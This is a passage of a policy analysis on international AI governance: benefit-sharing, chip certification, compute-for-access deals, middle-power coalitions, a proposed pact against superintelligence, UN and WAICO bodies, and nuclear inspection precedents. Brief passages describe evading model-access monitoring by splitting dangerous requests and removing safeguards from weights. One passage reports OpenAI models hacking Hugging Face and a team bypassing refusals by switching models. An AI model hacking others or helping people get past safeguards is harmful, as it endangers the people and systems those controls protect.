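A leading state can also share what it produces with its chips, which researchers call benefit-sharing. Scholefield and colleagues note that this could attract states far from the frontier. They also cite Dennis and colleagues (2025), who suggest that leading states may welcome benefit-sharing because it could win them a larger share of the world market. Forms of benefit-sharing differ in how far they spread dangerous capabilities and in whether the provider can withdraw the benefits later.

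| What the leading state shares | Risk of spreading dangerous capabilities | Whether it can take the benefit back |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Low | Not after payment |
| Finished technology, such as a new drug | Usually low | No |
| Use of a model over the internet | Moderate, lower with monitoring | Yes, at once |
| Rented computing time | Moderate, lower if users can only run approved models | Yes, at once |
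| Chips delivered to the partner | High without inspections | Only with a kill-switch |
| A copy of a model's weights | High | No |

Governments could combine several of these. Belfield mentions French proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

Monitored access lets a partner use a powerful model without possessing it. The model stays on the provider's computers, and the partner's users send it questions and receive answers. The provider can log the questions, block those about making a pathogen, and cut off a user who persists. It can also offer an older model, or one built for a single purpose such as medical diagnosis. A provider that hands over the weights loses these controls, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards with further training. Even with monitoring,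 a patient user can divide a dangerous project into questions that look harmless, or train another model on the answers.

The same controls make the benefit less dependable, because a provider that can block a terrorist can also cut off a ministry during a trade dispute. A provider that reads every question will also learn much about the partner's hospitals and armed forces. Belfield describes a compromise for the joint project, in which licensed organisations in each member state would hold the model's weights under monitoring, much as power stations receive low-enriched uranium from a central plant. A partner could then keep the model running if relations worsened, but the provider would have to trust the licensed organisation's security.

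Money and finished technology largely avoid this dilemma because they are fairly safe to give and hard to take back. A government with a poor record of keeping its promises might do better to offer more money and finished technology, and less online access.

### Whether chips will keep their value

All these designs are less effective if a country can do well without the chips that members withhold. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would greatly weaken the case for such institutions.

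Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A training run of 10²⁴ calculations would take 16 H100 chips about two years. After three years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days, because it would need 1/27 as much computation. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own.

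How much this weakens the offer depends on what a state wants. A government that hoped to compete with American developers would still need a certificate, because better algorithms also help countries with many chips. One that only wanted good software for its hospitals and tax offices could settle for a fixed level of capability, which would take fewer chips to reach each year.

Scher and colleagues would stop the improvement by restricting research into more efficient training, better chip designs and better ways of making chips. Under their draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The restrictions would help chips keep their value as an inducement, but they would also make joining less attractive, especially to the countries that host ASML and TSMC, whose business depends on making chips better. They would also weaken Belfield's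 argument about stockpiles, because if new chips stopped improving, an outsider's old ones would remain competitive until they wore out.

If only American allies ran the scheme, a country that refused inspections might buy chips from China's Huawei instead. A small country might need only 10,000 or so, which Beijing could spare as a political favour even though Huawei's output is still small beside Nvidia's and Chinese developers want the chips themselves.

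Buyers could also get around a certificate requirement through smugglers or American exporters. In 2024 Belfield thought smuggling was relatively small. A year later, Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Washington's H200 decision also showed that a large buyer might get good chips without a certificate.

Bringing China into the agreement would deal with much of the problem of a rival chip supplier, because Huawei's factories would then come under the same rules as TSMC's. It would also give Beijing a veto, which Japan and Taiwan would find hard to accept. An agreement limited to allies would keep Beijing out of the decisions but leave the rival supplier outside the rules.

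Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to withhold than chips. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ calculations and had released many openly. Some of the strongest open models came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using the released models, and would only limit further training of them. They estimated in late 2025 that if American developers stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If companies that close to the frontier keep publishing their models, a country that stays out will not fall far behind in the quality of the AI it can use.

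A country without a certificate would still need machines to run open models. Belfield points out that large-scale use requires advanced chips, as training does. A ministry could run an open model on a few servers, but a country that wanted AI in every school and company would need whole data centres, so a certificate that gave it access to chips would still be valuable.

If access to chips stopped working as leverage, certified states could still use the other half of the 2023 proposal, a ban on goods made with uncertified AI. The ban would work no matter how few chips a model needed or who made them, as long as the members' markets were large enough to matter. The European Union would then be a more important member than Taiwan. But customs officers would need a way to find out which AI a supplier had used, and companies now use AI to write software and design almost every kind of product.

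## The case for middle powers setting their own terms

Under a certification scheme or an alliance led by Washington, partners would mostly accept or refuse terms that others had written. Middle powers could instead strengthen their position before discussing obligations. In the joining condition set out earlier, this means raising *O*, what a state can expect if it stays out. A country that already has good AI on dependable terms is unlikely to admit inspectors in exchange for a promise of access, so whoever wants the inspections would have to offer more.

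Canadian officials already say they want to rely less on foreign AI. In September 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon told a Montreal conference that Canada must build AI at home or "rent" it from its neighbours (Reynolds, 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or 'rent' from neighbours, AI minister says*). David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, does not want his country to "be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border" (the companies with the largest cloud data centres). That reliance will be hard to avoid. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) reports that Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion of public money.

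Supporters of this view disagree about whether middle powers should trade what they have for access to American models, build their own AI, or press the United States and China to stop.

### Trading data centres for access to models

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a trade he calls compute-for-access. A country would help American companies quickly build large data centres on its territory. In return, an AI developer would guarantee by contract that customers there can buy the same models as American customers. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that a country able to offer a gigawatt of capacity within one or two years could probably get such a deal.

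Developers might agree to middle powers' terms because they are short of computing power. Another copy of an ordinary program costs a software company almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model takes up chips that could be serving someone else. Leicht concludes in *Cut Off* that a large market of willing buyers therefore has less influence over AI developers than it had over companies such as Microsoft. A country that adds computing power has more to offer. Developers may also want some data centres abroad as opposition to data centres grows in the United States.

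Many countries build data centres too slowly. Leicht's benchmark for a large one is 18 to 24 months, but a typical German project takes 42. Governments can change this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that India would rise from fifth to second in its ranking of locations if it built a year faster.

The host would enforce the contract through the electricity supply. It could offer cheap power for as long as access continued, and a developer that broke its promise would be left with an expensive building it couldn't power. American companies with money in the project would also have a reason to lobby Washington against restricting access, as in the coalition that the Carnegie researchers propose.

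Leicht prefers contracts with developers to agreements with the American government because Washington tends to bring unrelated disputes into technology deals. In December 2025, for instance, it brought up food safety standards in talks with Britain on a technology agreement that included data centres. But developers can back out of deals. OpenAI retreated from its part of the British plan, citing copyright and energy prices, and partly withdrew from a project in Norway, which Microsoft has taken over. A contract would therefore protect the host country properly only after the developer had spent a lot of money there.

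Leicht knew of no existing deal that guaranteed access. The United Arab Emirates was in no position to ask for it, because it was already having trouble getting permission to import the chips.

Equal commercial access would also leave gaps. The host would still lose a model whenever Americans did, as happened in the June 2026 suspension. The contract would not cover models too dangerous for general sale, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Leicht expects access to these models to require shared security standards, probably set by Washington. Firms and agencies would have to show that their computer systems and general security were good enough, and that they had no worrying ties to China.

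Such standards would be one-sided verification. American officials would learn how a Korean telecoms company protected its systems, but Korean officials would learn nothing about the American laboratory that made the model. A host with enough leverage could demand checks on the American side too, such as tests showing that the most advanced models would refuse to help any government dominate other countries.

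Access can also get worse without ending. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes overcharging, throttled supply and a complete cut-off, and recommends different protection against each. Software that can switch between developers makes overcharging harder. A country that rents computing power from several places is less exposed to a shortage in one of them. To prepare for a cut-off, a government needs secure data centres for its defence work and a weaker model to fall back on, perhaps from the French company Mistral.

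### Building independent capacity

Middle powers working together could develop AI capacity that is much more than a fallback. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends "modular sovereignty", or building independent capacity in some layers of AI while continuing to import others. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the parts that need scale, such as large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing. Each country would decide for itself how to use the results, and governments would create a market by committing to buy from one another's companies.

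The proposal concentrates on AI for industry and critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, power grids and ports. China, which installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, would be hard to beat on price, but buyers in these sectors may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Middle powers would still be only partly independent. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, is developing models for robots, but its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remain exposed to American export controls. Brookings expects a credible effort to cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions.

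*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the more ambitious claim that a partnership of middle powers could build models at or near the frontier. Without such a partnership, it argues, each country must either depend on foreign AI or limit its use and grow weaker. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and would receive rights to the models in proportion. Most of the work would be done at a few shared research centres, whose managers could act without waiting for every government to agree.

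The partnership would be stronger in talent than in computing power. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries outside the United States and China, although this includes people who have settled in America and may not want to leave. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had known AI clusters equivalent to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues hope the partnership can close some of this gap with new methods and a focus on reliability. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster for it $20.6 billion, which several governments could afford together.

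Leicht (2026) puts the cost far higher in *The Moonshot*, at about $500 billion over four years, because he prices an entire company that could reach the frontier and stay there. His estimates add up as follows.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit public opposition | $80 billion |
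| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Rented and borrowed computing power at the start | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht warns that his hardware figures could be far off, though he thinks the order of magnitude is right. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the project's most likely founders. For them, $500 billion over four years would be about 0.5 per cent of their combined economic output each year. They could afford that, but finance ministries would have to approve it for a project that might fail. Delay would also raise the price, by at least $100 billion in the first six months on Leicht's guess. He doubts that the project will happen and would try compute-for-access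 first.

Leicht sees little point in a cheaper national project that stays a few months behind the frontier. A weaker model would not replace the best ones if Washington restricted them, and companies could import the best ones if it didn't. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* still recommends a shared open model one or two steps behind, to keep the market competitive. Abecassis and colleagues also think a partnership that failed to reach the frontier would leave its members with useful researchers, data and infrastructure. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. Leicht does recommend a weaker model as insurance, so he mainly disagrees with the others about how much to spend on one.

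A successful project would make its members harder to bring into an AI agreement. They would have a better alternative to joining and more secrets to protect. They would also have more to give up, since the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban the training runs these governments had just paid for.

### Pressing the superpowers to stop

Some middle powers may prefer that nobody build superintelligence. One proposed agreement would let them try to prevent it without waiting for the United States or China to join. The agreement's designers argue that a country relying on a superpower's protection is making a "vassal's wager" that the superpower will keep control of its AI and then respect its allies' independence.

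Members would support a verification system such as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous research outside the system, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. Members would agree in advance which research would trigger which penalty, and they would act together so that the target could not easily retaliate against one of them alone. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as they would an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence, which the designers accept is a large departure from custom.

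The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, no country would have to confront a superpower with the support of only a few others. On rounded IMF and UN estimates for 2025, the thresholds are $23.4 trillion (a fifth of $117 trillion) and 1.64 billion people (a fifth of 8.2 billion). The European Union has a GDP of about $21.1 trillion and 450 million people, and India about $4.1 trillion and 1.46 billion. Together they have $25.2 trillion and 1.91 billion people, so they could bring the agreement into force by themselves.

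| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| European Union, UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | 7% | 3% | No |

Rich democracies could easily meet the GDP threshold but would need India or several other populous countries as well. Those countries would probably want something in return, such as cheap access to safe AI.

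The thresholds measure the size of the members' market, which determines how much their import restrictions would hurt, but not the members' control over chips. Europe and India would have ASML's machines but not TSMC's factories or the Korean memory makers. The four economies in the last row could do more damage to an American AI programme than many larger groups, yet they fall far short of both thresholds.

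Members would also lose the American models that compute-for-access is meant to secure, because they would refuse AI services from non-members. A government would accept such a large loss only if it took the danger of superintelligence very seriously.

The agreement's designers hope that as the group grows, each superpower will see that it could isolate the other by joining, and that the last one outside would then have to follow. Critics reply that a government expecting superintelligence within two to five years might accept enormous losses for the chance of a lasting advantage. The designers answer that sanctions could at least slow the superpowers down and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. But a threat of force against a nuclear-armed state would be dangerous and hard to believe, so the agreement would probably have to work early, through trade.

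### How the pace of AI changes the choice

The value of each strategy depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) sets out four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

In "Chokepoint World", AI progress is fast, a few companies pull far ahead, and the United States has both the means and a motive to restrict their best systems. Winter-Levy thinks some middle powers' best chance is then to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Compute-for-access would be less useful, because even Americans could not freely buy the best models. A joint frontier model would be more valuable in this world than in any other, but also harder to build. An agreement against superintelligence would also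 be most urgent here, with the least time to work.

Compute-for-access looks best in "Tiered Access", where the gap is large but progress is slow. A host has time to finish its data centres, and the better models are worth the effort. A joint project would also have a better chance of catching up.

If the gap is small, guaranteed access to the best model is worth much less, and $500 billion would be a poor investment. Countries would gain more by using AI well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In the "Adopt for Advantage" scenario, progress is slow and they can adapt gradually. Modular sovereignty suits them in this case because much of its spending goes on using AI in industry. In the "Transform or Die" scenario, progress is fast and they have to reorganise quickly.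 A small gap would also make an agreement against superintelligence harder to verify, because inspectors would have to watch many more developers close to the frontier.

Governments do not know which of these scenarios will occur. Winter-Levy finds that leverage over a supply-chain chokepoint is useful in almost all of them, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. Chatham House likewise lists specialising in one part of the supply chain among its paths for middle powers. This is a reason to spend on lithography, memory or specialised components before committing to a frontier model, which is worthwhile only if the gap is large.

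### How Washington might respond

Compute-for-access would probably provoke Washington least, because American companies would profit from it. Modular sovereignty carries more risk. According to Brookings, the United States might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part, or impose trade measures on semiconductors. A draft American letter about Pax Silica would rule out joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with Pax Silica, though it is unclear whether Washington sent the letter.

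A joint frontier model would be much more exposed to American pressure, since it would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents. Leicht also expects retaliation in unrelated areas, such as tariffs or intelligence sharing, including over Ukraine. He proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would hold back lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips if Washington blocked chip sales to the project. Nvidia needs these supplies and likes to have many customers, so it might persuade the American government to let the sales continue. Leicht suspects that Washington would not take the project seriously until it was well under way.

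Brookings rejects using supply-chain positions as threats, because this would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It would rather they stockpile chips, use several suppliers and write software that can move between data centres. These precautions could help a country get through a short dispute, but they would not supply the millions of chips a frontier project needs. Leicht's threat might secure those chips if Washington believed it. However, the Dutch would have to accept large losses at ASML to carry it out, and some American rules already apply to chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology.

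The agreement against superintelligence would challenge Washington most directly, and its designers admit their first version did not deal with American pressure on individual members. They suggest heavy penalties for any member that defects, and they think a government would be hard to buy off if it believed even a successful American superintelligence would end the country's independence. Few governments have said anything like that publicly, so most would probably be open to a good offer.

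### Whether middle powers would hold together

Middle powers also compete with one another. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) uses the episode to show how countries can use trade links as weapons. Liu recommends small coalitions in which each country supplies something the others lack. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies specialise in different parts of the light-based components for AI chips. Such a group may be easier to hold together, but it would have too little money for a frontier model and too few people for the agreement against superintelligence.

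Rivalry could also undermine compute-for-access. If Norway offers cheap electricity and asks for nothing in return, a developer has little reason to promise Germany equal access. Leicht recommends joint negotiations, and hosts could agree on minimum terms, but each would be tempted to undercut the others to win the investment. European governments already compete over where data centres will go and which national company will lead.

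The United States could exploit these divisions by offering one country a better deal. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a frontier project, partly because they need American security guarantees. He proposes that countries that do join pay most of their contribution at the start and lose it if they leave. That would make leaving expensive but also make governments more hesitant to join.

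Britain is being advised both to work with other middle powers and to secure its own access to AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* says the government should use its strengths to make Britain's continued access to AI valuable to Washington and the leading developers. Britain could try to do both, but negotiating an exemption for itself would weaken any joint demand. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) adds that Britain would need the support of the United States and China to secure global guardrails.

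Canada has gone further with Germany, and Solomon showcased the two countries' AI alliance at the Montreal conference, according to Hogg (2026) in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*. In October, Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the European Union to outline a Middle Power Charter. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wants the charter to cover technological sovereignty and AI governance.

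Cooperation on testing would be cheaper and less likely to provoke Washington. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April, after the UK AI Security Institute had evaluated Mythos, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. She also promised to publish best practice on evaluating models. Governments with their own examiners could judge an American developer's safety claims, and would know better which checks to demand before accepting any checks on their own territory.

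## The case for a body open to all states

Middle powers can bargain over AI because they have lithography machines, data centres or large markets. Most states have none of these, but supporters of a universal body think it would be a mistake to leave them out. They argue that states will accept inspectors only under rules they helped to write, and that a closed alliance cannot inspect the places it has most reason to worry about.

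### Ryan's argument against a closed coalition

Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, argued for a body open to all states in June 2026, in reply to Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies. Ryan agrees that governments should be able to keep dangerous models off the market. But he thinks any serious system for managing the risks needs verification and legitimacy, and that a coalition would not have enough of either.

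A coalition's inspectors could visit only member countries, which already trust one another fairly well. The inspectors could not enter laboratories in China or in any country that attracted developers by staying out. Yet a pathogen designed with AI in one of those places would spread to members too. Ryan's main precedent is the nuclear safeguards system, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

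Legitimacy has practical value too. Inspectors depend on the host government for visas, records and access to sites, and a government that sees the rules as someone else's can do the minimum to help. Ryan notes that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might distribute. Many of them are among the most exposed to AI-assisted attacks, because their hospitals cannot handle a sudden rush of patients and their power and water systems have weak cyber defences. He adds that democracies undermine their claim to write the rules when they exclude other countries from the process. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, said in Geneva in July that legitimacy grows as more people take part, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026).

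Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly open a process on verifying frontier AI before the next big jump in capability. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would play a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting. Designers would draw on decades of arms control to build checks that still work between rivals who distrust each other. A body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, a task the United Nations would share with regional organisations and independent assessors.

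The first three proposals need little from Washington or Beijing, since the General Assembly can start a process by majority vote and researchers can design checks without anyone's permission. The fourth needs both governments to agree, because General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states. A new body could block an American model only if the United States had agreed to let it.

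Ryan's proposals would give states a share in decisions but would not offer them chips, models or protection. A share in decisions may be enough for a country with few data centres, which would give up little by admitting inspectors. The Netherlands and South Korea would still want to know who would compensate them for lost exports.

### What the United Nations offers

The United Nations already has two AI bodies with worldwide membership. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution passed without a vote in August 2025, set up both. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country. It summarises existing research in an annual report, which must be "non-prescriptive". The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and researchers meet for up to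 two days a year.

The resolution does not require verification. It gives the panel no power to demand information from states or companies, limits the Dialogue to discussion, and excludes military AI from both. Without taking on any obligations, a state gets the panel's findings, a chance to speak, and perhaps some help with training and computing, which would have to come from UN agencies' existing resources and voluntary donations.

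The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need to cooperate. The list includes neither verification nor the "red lines" that, according to the research institute IISD, Secretary-General António Guterres had named among his priorities for the Dialogue.

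The Geneva co-chairs' summary gives some idea of what most states would want in exchange for inspections. It calls for "capacity, not access alone", which means computing power, data and trained people as well as the use of someone else's model. Providers have good reason to require checks on the chips they supply, so a state that wants its own data centre may find inspection a reasonable condition for getting them.

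### What China's organisation offers

China has gone further than the United Nations in setting out what members would receive. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

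The organisation's terms are easy to meet. Any state can apply, and the agreement sets no criteria for membership, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Members pay an annual contribution and can leave with a year's notice. In return, they get help with training, joint research and open-source software, and access to a platform that matches countries needing AI with suppliers. The conference where China launched the organisation also offered developing countries 5,000 training places, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

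The functions that Magliveras lists from the agreement do not include verification. The organisation is to align members' rules and technical standards, but he mentions no power to inspect members or check their reports. The agreement also covers only civilian AI. He thinks the organisation could later adopt binding rules without a new treaty. If those rules included checks, they would cover Chinese developers, which a coalition of democracies could not inspect.

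But no major Western democracy has joined, and being open to everyone has not made the organisation neutral. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and asks whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards. China has no formal veto, because the council can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. A member that relies on Chinese technology may still hesitate to vote for inspections that Beijing opposes. European critics doubt the project has achieved much so far. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful", though it warns Europe against ignoring it.

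### What the Manchester Compact would offer

Britain's proposal does include checks, but on companies. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
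- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail could become a form of AI verification if governments made it compulsory. But the announcement places no inspection duty on states and specifies no consequences for a country whose developers refuse the experts. The details may become clearer when the UK AI Security Institute publishes its proposed standards, due before the G20 meets in Miami.

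Burnham is also offering other countries the institute's expertise. A government without its own examiners could use that help to test a model before its hospitals or banks relied on it. The benefit is modest, but Britain can provide it without needing American permission to export chips.

The G20 is a smaller forum than the other two. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, so many states in Asia and Latin America would have no representative. But it includes both the United States and China, which neither WAICO nor Washington's Pax Silica does. In September its members backed an American-led preference for existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). A compact that relied on national bodies such as Britain's institute might be compatible with that position, but a new international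 inspectorate probably would not be.

### The failure of the biological weapons protocol

Universal talks on inspection have failed before. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. During the 1990s, members negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and admit inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, ending about a decade of work. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing biodefence research and companies' trade secrets. The other members did not go ahead without the United States.

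This counts against a simple version of the case for a universal body. American negotiators had taken part in the talks for years, and the United States still rejected the result. Helping to write the rules may make a state more willing to accept inspection, but it mattered less to the United States than the secrets it thought it would lose. AI developers have valuable secrets too, and the same chips can run permitted and forbidden work, much as a laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. However, a large training run is harder to hide than a biological laboratory because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

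The United States remains reluctant to accept universal rules. In September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). An American delegate who objected to how the United Nations chose its scientific panel said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence, according to the Inquirer. If the United States stayed out, a UN inspectorate would have no access to most of the world's frontier developers. Ryan's complaint that a coalition cannot see where the risks lie would then apply to the universal body too.

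The UN process is slow even when nobody blocks it. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a wider review of UN digital policy in the General Assembly session that opens that September. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) predicts that results will take several years. If Amodei is right about how soon far more powerful AI will arrive, that could be too late.

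Ryan acknowledges the collapse in 2001 and replies that if verification is difficult, governments should begin early. His argument is persuasive for the technical work, because Harack and colleagues estimate that data-centre checks are about five years away, and governments can start developing them before they agree on a treaty. A method that confirmed compliance without revealing a model would also address one of the objections the United States raised in 2001. An early start does less to solve the political problem. The biological negotiators had a full draft after years of preparation, but the United States still rejected it.

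Amodei has suggested a way to get agreement sooner. Roytburg reports that in September Amodei urged the UN Security Council to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments. This would let more states join at the start, but for some time they would have to trust one another to comply.

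### What rival offers do to a partner's outside option

While the UN talks continue, Washington is recruiting members for Pax Silica and Beijing for WAICO. Kazakhstan has joined both. It entered Pax Silica in late June 2026 (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy*), and its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence."

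Suppose one group asks for inspections and a rival group does not. Let *R* be the value of the rival's offer. A state that can belong to both groups receives *R* whether or not it accepts the inspections, so *R* doesn't affect its decision. If it has to choose one group, *R* becomes part of its outside option, and the lowest acceptable *q* rises from (*C* + *O*) ÷ *B* to (*C* + *O* + *R*) ÷ *B*. The earlier starting numbers (*B* = 10, *C* = 3 and *O* = 4) give the following results.

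| Rival's offer | *R* | Lowest *q* at which the state accepts inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 |
| Modest, and the state can join both groups | 2 | 0.7 |
| Modest, and the state must choose | 2 | 0.9 |
| Generous, and the state must choose | 4 | none (it would have to be 1.1) |

The second row assumes that the two offers do not overlap. If both groups supply chips, the second supply is worth less than the first, so *B* falls and the state becomes harder to persuade even when it can join both.

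Kazakhstan may not be able to stay in both groups. In September it was the only country that had joined both, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*, and Washington was signalling that Kazakhstan might have to choose. The draft letter about Pax Silica also suggests this. Forcing a choice makes sense for Washington if its offer is much better. Otherwise, Washington could drive away a state that would have accepted checks while keeping its Chinese training courses.

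A country that chose Beijing could also keep using Chinese open models, which are sometimes more useful than American ones. Roytburg says Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council about defending his company after OpenAI's models hacked it. His team first tried closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team switched to an open Chinese model.

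Governments that have joined WAICO are already wary of conditions on technology. At the Security Council, Pakistan, one of the founding members, warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Members of a universal body would therefore demand chips and training as well as votes. The body would have no chips or training of its own to give, so it would need the United States and China to supply them. If both powers attached the same inspections to what they supplied, a partner could no longer avoid those inspections by changing sides.

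## How allies were brought into nuclear and missile inspections

All four approaches assume that rich, technically advanced states would admit foreign inspectors if the terms were good enough. Allies of the United States have done so at least twice, in return for some mix of protection, trade and a say in decisions. During the 1970s, West Germany, Japan and Italy opened their nuclear industries to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In December 1987, five NATO countries agreed to let Soviet inspectors visit missile bases on their territory. The nuclear agreement took about a decade, and at one point American officials considered dropping compulsory inspections to save the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The missile agreement took only three days after the signing of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, probably because the host countries had much less to hide.

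### Why West Germany, Japan and Italy objected

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, lets countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire any and accepts IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. West Germany, Japan and Italy had young nuclear industries and strong competitors in the United States, Britain and France. The treaty would put inspectors in their plants but not in their competitors', and the three countries feared industrial spying, lost business and a permanently lower rank.

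The United States could not go ahead without its allies. In November 1967 the chief Soviet negotiator called West German membership essential, according to *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), an official U.S. State Department history that was originally secret. The United States had also promised not to agree to any treaty language that its NATO allies had not seen.

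### Protecting industrial secrets

In March 1967 Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, raised the risk of industrial espionage with William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency. The American ambassador in Bonn had expected the Germans to worry about inspectors from Eastern Europe in particular. One German diplomat suggested that inspectors check only the flow of nuclear material, and the science minister asked whether machines could do some of the work. Japanese diplomats also wanted inspectors to concentrate on the material, and told American experts that it would be "completely unbearable" if the treaty obstructed Japanese research.

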